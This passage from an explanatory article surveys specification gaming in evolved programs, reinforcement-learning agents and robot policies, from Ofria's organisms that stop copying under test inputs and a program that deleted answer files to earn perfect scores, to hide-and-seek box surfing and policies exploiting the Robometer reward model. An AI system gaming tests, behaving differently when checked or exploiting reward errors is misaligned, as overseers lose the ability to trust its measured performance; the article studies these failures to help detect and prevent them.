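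Selection favored measured speed, but the creature's behavior could respond only to what it sensed. If Sims had put a creature that had evolved to twitch into the repaired simulator without letting it evolve further, it would probably have kept twitching and made little progress. Lehman and colleagues do not report such a trial, only what later generations did after the repair.

### Tests that differed from what they stood for

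Charles Ofria's digital organisms exploited a test instead of a physics engine. They were small computer programs that copied themselves, and they did so faster if they performed certain computing tasks. Ofria wanted to keep improvements in copying speed from interfering with his study of how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

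Copying rates should then have stopped rising, but they stayed level only for a time before beginning to climb. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Outside the test, with other inputs, they copied themselves faster than before.

Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, but no organism needed to represent a test. If one mutation speeds up copying on all inputs, and another does so only on inputs that differ from the test's, the system deletes the first mutant and keeps the second. Over many generations, the population fills with programs whose speed depends on the inputs.

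Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose because some organisms evolved to use the randomness to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. The system tested an organism only after a new mutation, so after one lucky pass, its unmutated descendants could all benefit from the task. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment, and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

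The collection also includes cases of evolved programs exploiting software tests. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

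In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores even though they were plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the test function gave full marks whenever the files were missing.

Selection may not have favored deleting the files, although the deletion resembles tampering with an examiner. It gave perfect scores to the program's peers as well, so the program gained no advantage over them. The program could have deleted the files by accident, after which the scores no longer distinguished good programs from bad. By contrast, the program that returned an empty list got a high score only for itself. Lehman and colleagues report that in both experiments the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function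 or forbidding certain behaviors.

### A circuit that relayed radio signals

Working with real hardware, where nothing can violate physics, removes only part of the problem, as a case from 2002 shows. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady alternating signal. An oscillator normally uses a capacitor to set its timing, but Layzell wanted one that did without. A computer wired up each candidate from ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches, then measured its output.

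The target was 25,000 cycles per second. The computer took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds and calculated the average amplitude $a$ and frequency $f$, along with the lowest and highest frequencies. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second, the score was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right),$$

where $k$ is a constant. The fraction equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal, and the term in parentheses is largest at the target frequency. At lower frequencies, the score was simply $a$. Layzell had to reward amplitude even when the output was noise, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate and evolution would otherwise have had nothing to build on.

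Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a very high resistance. The radio signals were steady enough to earn a good score over 2 milliseconds, which is only 50 cycles at the target frequency.

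The physics was real and the meter accurately measured the output signal, but the measurement did not show whether the circuit had generated that signal or picked it up from the room. This was closer to sensor spoofing than to a simulator exploit, and a longer sampling window or a shielded room might have exposed it. Bird and Layzell describe no such fix because they were more interested in the radio than in the missing oscillator. They present the radio as a rare example of a device that constructed a new kind of sensor for itself.

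Even the real oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell report that circuits in earlier experiments had used the oscilloscope that measured them as part of their own wiring and failed without it.

Bird and Layzell argue that a sensor like the evolved radio could not in practice evolve in simulation, because the programmer must decide in advance how sensors and environment can interact. This is convincing for radio waves, which a simulator contains only if someone adds them. But a programmer can also create an interaction without anticipating it. For example, programmers who chose the Euler method did not intend its numerical errors to give energy to simulated creatures that twitched.

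### Hide-and-seek

Learning algorithms exploit simulators too. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics simulator MuJoCo. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The agents could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

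The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. After 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The experimenters called this box surfing.

The agents could slide a box along while standing on it because they moved by applying a force directly to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. Grabbing the box attached it to the agent, so the same force moved both. A person standing on a crate can't slide it along just by pushing, because their feet push back on the crate as hard as the crate pushes on them. The simulator calculated the agents' motion correctly, but from a rule that didn't account for where the force came from.

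This time the hiders responded first. They learned to lock every box before building their shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time, and the hiders' average reward continued to fall. The experimenters had dealt with another problem themselves, by giving a penalty of −10 to agents that strayed too far from the play area. In its summary of the project, Packt Hub reports that without such a penalty hiders occasionally learned to pick up a box and run away with it forever, and that hiders also exploited the physics of contact to remove ramps from the play area. OpenAI, where most of the experimenters worked, said that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine, but gave no count.

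As in Sims's experiments, the agents did not receive the score as an input. Their inputs included the positions of objects in view. A surfing seeker had to find a box, a ramp and a shelter in a layout that changed from game to game, whereas one of Sims's creatures might only repeat a rhythm. Baker and colleagues found that this variety helped the strategies emerge. When they removed the walls, the agents got through only two or four of the six stages and never learned to surf.

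### What "actual" means inside a simulator

Whether box surfing was a simulator exploit depends on what the simulator was for. Feldt's program simulated equipment on a ship, so a real landing could have contradicted its score, but hide-and-seek had no real arena to check against. The seekers did see the hiders by the game's only definition of seeing. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* notes that the researchers did not expect surfing, but nothing in the rules prohibited climbing on boxes. If someone had trained the seekers to prepare for using wheeled robots, the same move would have been an exploit, since a robot riding on a box can't use its wheels to move the box.

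Sims's creatures fall somewhere in between. No one was going to build them, but the program was supposed to follow the laws of motion, so its results can be checked against something outside the code. One way to do this is to run the same creature again with a smaller time step. As the step shrinks, a simulation of the spring gets closer to the true motion and the spurious energy disappears. A swimmer that moves fast only when the step is coarse is therefore exploiting a numerical error. Box surfing would still work with a smaller step because it follows from the rules of the game. A coding mistake in the handling of collisions might also persist, and finding it would require a comparison with another simulator.

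A team at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play the Atari game Q*bert. After completing the first level in a particular way, the agent triggered a bug that stopped the game from advancing and kept awarding points. It scored nearly a million, where the previous best was about 24,000. An ordinary video game may have no real-world counterpart to compare with, but the purpose of the experiment can still supply a standard outside the program. The agent succeeded if the aim was a high score, but the score was misleading if the researchers wanted it to indicate skill at playing Q*bert.

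In the game *NERO*, players train robots, and some robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls. The developers fixed this bug in the game engine rather than accept it as a feature of the game's world, because players built the walls to teach robots to go around obstacles. The robots then learned to walk around the walls.

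## Studies that compare simulated success with real performance

Sims's simulated creatures had no physical versions to compare them with. Roboticists who train a policy in simulation usually intend to run it on a real robot, so they can measure its performance in both settings. The difference between the two is called the reality gap. A gap alone does not show that a policy exploited the simulator, because a policy can also fail on hardware when a motor responds late or a camera image is blurred.

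### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether success in Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes, predicts success on a robot. They placed cardboard obstacles in a room of 6.5 by 10 meters, scanned the room in 3D and loaded the scan into Habitat. Nine trained navigation policies then made the same trips in the real room and in the simulated copy. On each trip, a policy had to drive a small wheeled robot to within 20 centimeters of a given point and declare that it had arrived. Each policy attempted five trips three times in each of three obstacle arrangements, for a total of 405 runs in the simulator and 405 on the robot. The robot runs took about 40 hours.

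When Habitat was set up much as it had been for a public 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. This was partly because all but one of the policies succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, so their simulated success rates were almost the same, while their real success rates varied widely. A finer score that also rewards short paths had a correlation of 0.60, but ranking the policies by their simulated scores still put 9 of the 36 possible pairs in the wrong order.

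Kadian and colleagues traced much of the problem to collisions. When the simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as many video games do to make movement smooth for players. A policy could therefore steer into an obstacle and slip around the corner, whereas the real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line between its start and end points, even if the line cut through the wall, so the slide counted as a shortcut in the score.

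They then looked for the simulator settings that best matched the robot, without changing the nine policies. They switched sliding on or off and varied how much random error there was in the simulated robot's movements. The best match had no sliding and no random error. With these settings, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path-length score, and the number of misordered pairs fell from 9 to 5.

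Kadian and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than the one they make, that the gap was largely due to agents learning to exploit the simulator. Only three of the nine policies trained with sliding on. The other six trained in a version that stopped them at walls, so they can't have learned to use sliding, yet five of them also had higher path-length scores in the scanned room when it was on. Sliding also helps a policy that clips a corner by accident.

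Tests in scans of other buildings give some evidence that policies also learn to exploit sliding. Turning sliding off in those scans lowered the path-length score by an average of 0.27 for the three policies trained with it and 0.17 for the other six. But the three were also trained without random movement error, so sliding may not account for the whole difference. On the real robot, the three averaged a path-length score of 0.61, against 0.55 for the others, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world.

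### Training inside a learned game

A programmer chose Habitat's sliding rule, but exploitable rules can also arise unintentionally when a simulator is learned. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what will happen next. A policy can then train on these predictions instead of in the original environment. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the network's blind spots then act as new laws of physics that the policy can exploit.

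*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second learned to use those numbers and the player's move to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a controller with only 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in the predicted game, without using the real one.

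In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the monsters from firing at all during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game. Unlike Sims's creatures, the controller could respond directly to the workings of its simulator, because its inputs included the prediction network's internal state. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

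Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five values of a setting called temperature, then tested each controller in the real game. The prediction network produces a range of possible next moments, and the temperature controls how randomly the program picks from that range. Their scores come from this experiment, and they give none for the fireball trick.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
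|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so the controller with the best score in the learned game did no better than chance in the real one. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller needed no trick to score well. The program almost always picked the most likely next moment, in which monsters don't fire. Any controller would have survived, so evolution could not select for better ones.

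Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back and made them less predictable. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that the added randomness makes flaws in the simulator harder to exploit. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the learned one, which was now harder. At 1.30, the learned game was so difficult that the controller learned less, although its real scores varied less from game to game.

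### A walking robot that almost never fell in imagination

The same problem arises with robots. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The model takes the robot's last 32 states and joint commands as input and predicts the next state, 50 times per simulated second. A separate network predicts whether the robot has fallen. Policies train on chains of these predictions, called "imagined" motion.

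Singh rebuilt the simulator and trained it on the data its developers had released, 200 seconds of simulated trotting. He then trained policies in three of the rebuilt simulators and tested them in his own MuJoCo physics model of the robot, so the comparison was between simulators and involved no hardware. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the MuJoCo model, so it was possible for a policy to do well in this test.

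Three of the policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in imagination, but in all 80 episodes in the MuJoCo model. Their imagined rewards were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. The fourth policy, trained in the developers' released version of the simulator, ranked last by imagined reward, at 2.07, but it was the only one that could walk in the MuJoCo model, where it fell in just 10% of its episodes.

Singh found that the recording contained no falls, so the fall predictor had nothing to learn from. Suppose a network gives a probability $q_t$ that the robot has fallen at step $t$, and training uses the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. If the answer is "no" at every recorded step, the loss is

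$$-\sum_t \log(1-q_t),$$

which is smallest when every $q_t$ is zero. A network that always outputs zero therefore fits the recording perfectly, and the data cannot correct it if it also outputs zero for a robot lying on its side. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true motion leading up to real falls, they predicted a fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

The network that predicted motion had a similar weakness, since it had been trained on a single gait and about twenty combinations of speed and direction. Training then moved the policies away from the recorded data, and their imagined states and commands ended up 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from it as those of the developers' policy. The recording did not constrain the predictions there, and because the fall predictor almost never signaled a fall, a motion that would topple the robot did not reduce the policy's reward.

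More varied data didn't solve the problem by itself. Singh generated 6 million steps in the MuJoCo model, including noisy and random motion, and trained new simulators on them, but policies trained in those simulators didn't walk either. One learned to end its imagined episodes after a single step, because a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed the reward for walking. Singh attributes part of this to two mistakes in how he trained the simulators, so the lack of falls in the original data could still have caused the original failure.

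A bad simulator is also hard to spot from its prediction errors. Singh made 18 copies of the released simulator and trained each a little further on MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted motion one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original, but for 13 of them, most of the resulting policies failed to walk. A better check was to take a policy already known to walk, run it in each simulator, and see how well it followed its commands. Singh cautions that this check may only measure how far a copy has drifted from the simulator in which the trusted policy was trained.

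### Video models that turn missed grasps into successes

Several 2026 studies found a similar shortage of failures in video world models, which predict what a robot's cameras will show if the robot carries out a series of actions. Researchers use these models to test or train policies without a robot. The models are trained mostly on recordings of successful demonstrations, in which an object nearly always rises after the gripper closes. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) both describe models that show an object rising even when the gripper missed it.

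Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often models predict success for actions that fail. They took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and changed the actions from some point onward, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They then ran the altered actions to see which ones failed. On one group of tasks, a released model predicted success for 79% of 484 failures. After further training on the official data, the figure was 80%.

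To fix this, they trained the model on altered demonstrations together with the true outcomes. The share of failures predicted to succeed dropped to between 30% and 43% in four separately trained models. On a physical arm, a similar measure fell from 90% to 33%. Training on ordinary failures collected from a running policy helped much less. With the same amount of data, it separated the average scores of successful and failed actions by 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the altered demonstrations. This is probably because an altered demonstration shows how taking a different action from the same starting point changes the outcome.

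The repair also increased the share of real successes that one of the repaired models mistook for failures, from 31% to 38%. A model that always predicted failure would never mistake a failure for a success. Xu and colleagues found that the released model almost always predicted failure on another group of tasks. It predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99.7% of successes.

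Wang and colleagues tested whether ProWorld, a video model, could stand in for a robot when evaluating policies. For three policies on four tasks, success rates in its generated video had a correlation of 0.95 with real ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other video models. ProWorld's training data included 71 hours from a physics simulator with many failed attempts, but the correlation was already 0.93 without them. Adding them mainly reduced how much the generated video overstated success. If $x$ is the real success rate in percent, the best-fitting line for the generated rate changed from $0.76x + 18.4$ to $0.82x + 10.5$, so a policy that always fails on the robot would appear to succeed about 11% of the time instead of 18%. The correlation changed little because it measures whether two sets of scores rise together, not whether they are equal.

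Li and colleagues improved their video model without running any altered actions, so they had no real videos to compare with its predictions. People marked visible defects in generated videos, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. The researchers trained a reward model to detect these defects and used its scores to train the video model further. In a test of 160 altered action sequences, human judges found implausible interactions in 48% of the videos before this training and 6% after it. Because the judges rated plausibility, they could have accepted a video that showed a believable miss where the real gripper would have succeeded. The reward model could also score some videos incorrectly.

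Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, left the video model as it was and changed the reward that the policy receives. A separate network estimates how unreliable each stretch of generated video is, as a score $H$ from 0 to 1, and the training program reduces the reward $R$ to

$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the discount. With $\alpha = 1$, an apparent success in video with $H = 0.8$ earns only a fifth of the usual reward. The average success rate on three groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.7% before this training to 63.7%, against 60.9% for the best competing method. On a real robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40, a difference that could easily be chance. The network learned to estimate unreliability from four measures of image and motion quality, so a clean-looking video of a false success might still earn nearly full reward.

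### Why selection finds errors that no policy seeks

Exploiting a simulator can look deliberate, but picking the highest score among many candidates is enough to favor the simulator's errors. Suppose a simulator reports the speed of gait $i$ as

$$\hat v_i = v_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the true speed and $\varepsilon_i$ is the simulator's error for that gait. Assume that each error is as likely to help as to hurt, with an average of zero. Training keeps the gait $w$ with the highest reported speed, while $b$ is the gait that is truly fastest. Since $w$ has the highest report, $\hat v_w \ge \hat v_b$. Averaged over the possible errors, the right side is just $v_b$, and no gait is truly faster than $b$. Therefore

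$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v_w] \;\ge\; v_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[v_w].$$

On average, the winner's reported speed is at least as high as its true speed, even though the simulator is not biased toward any gait. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

To see how large the effect can be, take 100 gaits that all have a true speed of 1.0 meters per second, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density, the largest of 100 errors, in standard deviations, averages

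$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 100\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{99}\,dx \approx 2.51.$$

The winner therefore appears to run at about $1.0 + 2.51 \times 0.2 \approx 1.5$ meters per second. Any particular gait has only a 0.6% chance of appearing to exceed 1.5, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 46%. On hardware, the winner would run at 1.0, the same speed as the other 99. Running it again in the same simulator would not reveal the error, because the simulator would model that gait the same way and repeat it.

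A wider search makes the overestimate larger. The winner among 10 such gaits would appear to run at about 1.31, and the winner among 1,000 at about 1.65. If the gaits differ in true speed, selection also produces some real improvement. If true speeds vary around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner among 100 would appear to run at 1.56 but truly run at about 1.11, so four fifths of its apparent lead over the average would be error.

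Real training can produce smaller or larger errors than this example. Similar gaits tend to have similar errors, so 100 variations on one gait give fewer than 100 independent chances of a large error. But training also builds new candidates from the highest-scoring ones, so later candidates can inherit and enlarge an error that raises the score. The search can also move into regions where the errors are bigger, as Singh's policies did when they left the recorded data.

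The same overestimate occurs when researchers choose simulator settings. Kadian and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.844 after trying 22 combinations of settings on the same nine policies, and the correlation would probably be somewhat lower for nine new policies. Most of the improvement is likely to be real, since the real robot does stop when it hits a wall.

Errors can also be systematic. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a robotic fish in a simulator that calculates the force of the water from the tail's speed at each instant and ignores the swirling wake. The speed of a tail beat with amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$ is proportional to $Af$, so a large stroke once a second produces the same simulated thrust as a stroke one fifth the size five times a second. Policies that could command the motor directly converged on the rapid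 flutter, as Sims's swimmers had converged on twitching.

Maloney and colleagues restricted the policy rather than improving the simulated water. They let it adjust the size, timing and direction of a rhythmic stroke, but capped the stroke's frequency to match the range over which they had checked the simulator against the real fish. The resulting policy used slow, wide strokes and, in an outdoor pool, brought the fish to within 5 centimeters of 11 of 22 fixed targets. They expected a fluttering policy to fail on the real fish but never tested one, so its real performance is unknown.

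### What a failed transfer shows

If they had tried the behavior in the pool and it had failed, they would have learned that it depended on some feature of the simulation that the pool lacked. They still could not have concluded that the policy was using the simulator's error to keep its score up, because a policy can score well in simulation and badly in reality without any exploit.

The Doom scores alone don't show why the controller failed. The controller trained at the lowest temperature scored 2,086 in simulation and 193 in the real game because it had never had to dodge a fireball, but one that had learned to extinguish every fireball could have produced the same scores. A walking policy trained with motors that respond instantly may fall over on a robot whose motors respond late, even if the instant response never earned it any extra reward. In the example with 100 gaits, the winner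 came first because its error happened to be the most favorable, though its result could be mistaken for a successful exploit.

One test is to run a random policy in the suspect simulator. If it also scores well, the simulator is merely too easy. A random policy would have scored well in the Doom simulator at the lowest temperature, since the monsters never fired. Another test is to correct the suspected error without retraining the policy, as Kadian and colleagues did by switching off sliding. If the simulated score drops, the score depended on the error. If it drops more for policies trained with the error than for otherwise identical policies trained without it, that would be evidence that the first group had learned to rely on the error.

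Even when a policy has learned to rely on a simulator error, that doesn't show which quantity it is tracking. Habitat's policies received camera images, their own position and heading, and the location of the goal, but not their path-length score. A policy that slid along walls could have been tracking its distance to the goal and using whatever movement reduced it, or it could have had a habit of driving straight at the goal and letting the walls redirect it. An experimenter could test this by switching learning off and rearranging the walls so that sliding helped on some routes and led into dead ends on others. A policy that tracked its distance to the goal should touch walls mainly where sliding helped, while one with a fixed habit would slide into the dead ends too. Kadian and colleagues report no such test.

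The agent that extinguished fireballs is more likely to have been tracking something, because its movements changed when a fireball began to form. It may have been adjusting its behavior to keep the room free of fireballs, or it may have learned one reaction to one pattern in the prediction network's internal state. To find out, Ha and Schmidhuber would have had to block that reaction inside the learned game and see whether the agent found another way to stop the fireballs. Moving the agent to the real game can't distinguish between these explanations, because it changes the images, the monsters' behavior and the effect of every move at once.

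## Experiments with robots rewarded by camera-based models

Policies can exploit errors in a network that detects success, just as they can exploit errors in a simulator. A real robot has no exact record of where every object is, so researchers often train a network to detect success from camera images and use its output as the reward. Early versions were classifiers trained to distinguish images of a finished task from images of an unfinished one. Training then pushes the policy toward whatever images score highest. These images can be unlike any in the classifier's training data, so the classifier may mislabel them as successes.

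In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed to keep training the classifier while the policy learns, using the states the policy currently reaches as added examples of failure. A state that scores well by mistake then tends to lose its high score. They compared this method with a fixed classifier, whose examples of failure came from random movements. When a simulated arm had to push a block to a goal, the policy trained with the fixed classifier left the block nearly three times as far away as the policy trained with their method.

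In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) had the program question a person at regular intervals. It showed the person the image that the classifier had rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and asked whether it was one. A policy exploits a classifier through its false positives, which turn up among the highest-scoring images. With 25 to 75 questions per run, a real arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. It succeeded in every test trial, whereas with a fixed classifier it failed every trial. The failures don't prove exploitation, since the robot would also learn nothing from a classifier whose score barely changes as it nears the goal.

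### Reward models for many tasks

A classifier of this kind has to learn each task separately. Recent reward models are vision-language models, which take a video and a written instruction, so one model can score many tasks.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained such models to score a finished attempt from 1 to 5. Because most robot recordings show successes, they created failures by cutting videos short or changing the instruction paired with a video. For example, a robot putting a pepper in a pot has failed if the instruction was to clean the pot. With RoboReward's scores as the reward, a real robot arm's success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the rewards. In simulation, reward models that scored held-out videos more accurately produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

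*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model of the same name, trained on more than a million recordings. For each frame of a video, the model estimates how far the task has progressed and how likely the task is to be complete. It also learned to pick which of two videos better fits an instruction, so it could learn from failed attempts that nobody had scored. On one real-robot task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer as the reward, but only to 55% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues say RoboReward did worse because it often gave its top score to the wrong behavior, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

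### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer has a similar weakness, which can go unnoticed because success rises at the same time. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimeters. The upper drawer started partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure if the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimeters further out. They took these labels from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which Robometer did not receive.

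A diffusion policy controlled the arm. This type of network starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of movements. The policy had first learned from demonstrations, and its inputs were images from two cameras and readings of the robot's own state. A third camera filmed the attempt for Robometer, and the reward was Robometer's estimate, after eight frames, of the probability that the robot had completed the task. The policy received neither the third camera's images nor the reward as input.

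As a control, Luo and colleagues trained the same initial policy in the same way with a ground-truth reward, calculated from how far the middle drawer had opened. They did five training runs with each reward, with 5,040 attempts per run, and tested every final policy on the same 512 episodes. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of those episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

| Reward | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
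|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Every Robometer run increased wrong-object failures more than any ground-truth run did. If the reward made no difference, a separation this complete, in either direction, would occur in only 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result. Everything but the reward was the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

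The published method gives a reward for estimated progress at every step and counts the attempt as finished once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the prediction exceeded this threshold in 73% of real successes and 89% of failures involving the wrong object.

Even the rise in success overstates the improvement. Across all eight Robometer runs, about half of the rise came from attempts in which the arm opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one further out. With the ground-truth reward, such attempts accounted for about a quarter of the rise.

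Luo and colleagues also trained from a second initial policy, on a different drawer layout, and compared each test episode before and after training. Training mostly turned attempts that had opened neither drawer far enough into attempts that opened one of them. Over five Robometer runs, 302 of these attempts became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 former successes became wrong-object failures.

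They then ran the policies from the first set of experiments on a real arm and cabinet, without further training. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. Policies from three Robometer runs did so in 24.2%, and policies from three ground-truth runs in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the ground truth. The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than the ground-truth policies, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

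A simulator exploit would probably have failed on the real cabinet, but this behavior didn't depend on faulty physics. The upper drawer really opened and the camera showed it accurately, but Robometer scored the image incorrectly. If we count the camera and the reward model together as the sensor, the case resembles the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp, except that here nothing blocked the camera's view.

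### Why the reward model looked accurate

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. For Robometer on the initial policy's attempts, it was 0.850, where 0.5 is guessing. But of the 424 failures, only 72 were wrong-object failures, and 352 were attempts that had opened neither drawer far enough. Robometer ranked successes above the second group 91.4% of the time, but above wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

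$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

The easy comparisons make up 83% of the total, so the overall accuracy hides near-chance accuracy on the rest. This also limits what we can conclude from Lee and colleagues' correlation between accuracy and success rate, because the success rate does not show whether the remaining failures became worse.

Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos, changing only the instructions, to find out what Robometer had missed.

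| Instruction given to Robometer | Mean score when the middle drawer opened | Mean score for wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The scores collapsed when the instruction described an unrelated task, so the instruction did matter. But when it named the top drawer, videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher. Robometer could tell opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. This may be partly because its developers taught it to follow instructions by pairing videos of different tasks, and many such pairs presumably differ in more than which of two similar objects the robot moved. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene.

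The problem extends beyond drawers. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. General-purpose vision-language models often lowered their estimate of progress when a robot dropped something, but did so much less reliably when it put an object in the wrong place. Robometer was among the specialized models that responded most clearly to wrong placements, yet it caught at most half of them. When the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the models that compared two images at a time still reported progress. None of the evaluators could report that it had too little evidence to judge. The survey did not train policies on these judgments, so it shows that similar errors are widespread but not how often policies would learn to exploit them.

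### When a failure becomes more common

Robometer gave wrong-object failures slightly lower scores than successes on average (0.61 against 0.64). Training still made these failures more common because they scored far above most of the attempts they could replace.

The mathematics is simplest for a form of training that rewards high scores but penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

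$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward for an attempt and $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the probabilities of different attempts have changed, and the temperature $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution reweights each attempt $\tau$ exponentially, as in the invented example of the grasping hand, but with its reward divided by the temperature:

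$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

The initial policy's shares were 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-object failures and 68.7% other failures. Suppose, with invented values, that every attempt of each kind scores 0.60, 0.55 and 0.15 respectively. At $\beta = 1$, the formula gives

$$0.172\,e^{0.60} \approx 0.313,\qquad 0.141\,e^{0.55} \approx 0.244,\qquad 0.687\,e^{0.15} \approx 0.798.$$

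Dividing each by their sum, 1.356, gives new shares of about 23%, 18% and 59%. Successes and wrong-object failures both grow because both score above the initial average of 0.28. A lower temperature allows the policy to change more:

| Temperature $\beta$ (invented scores) | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 59% |
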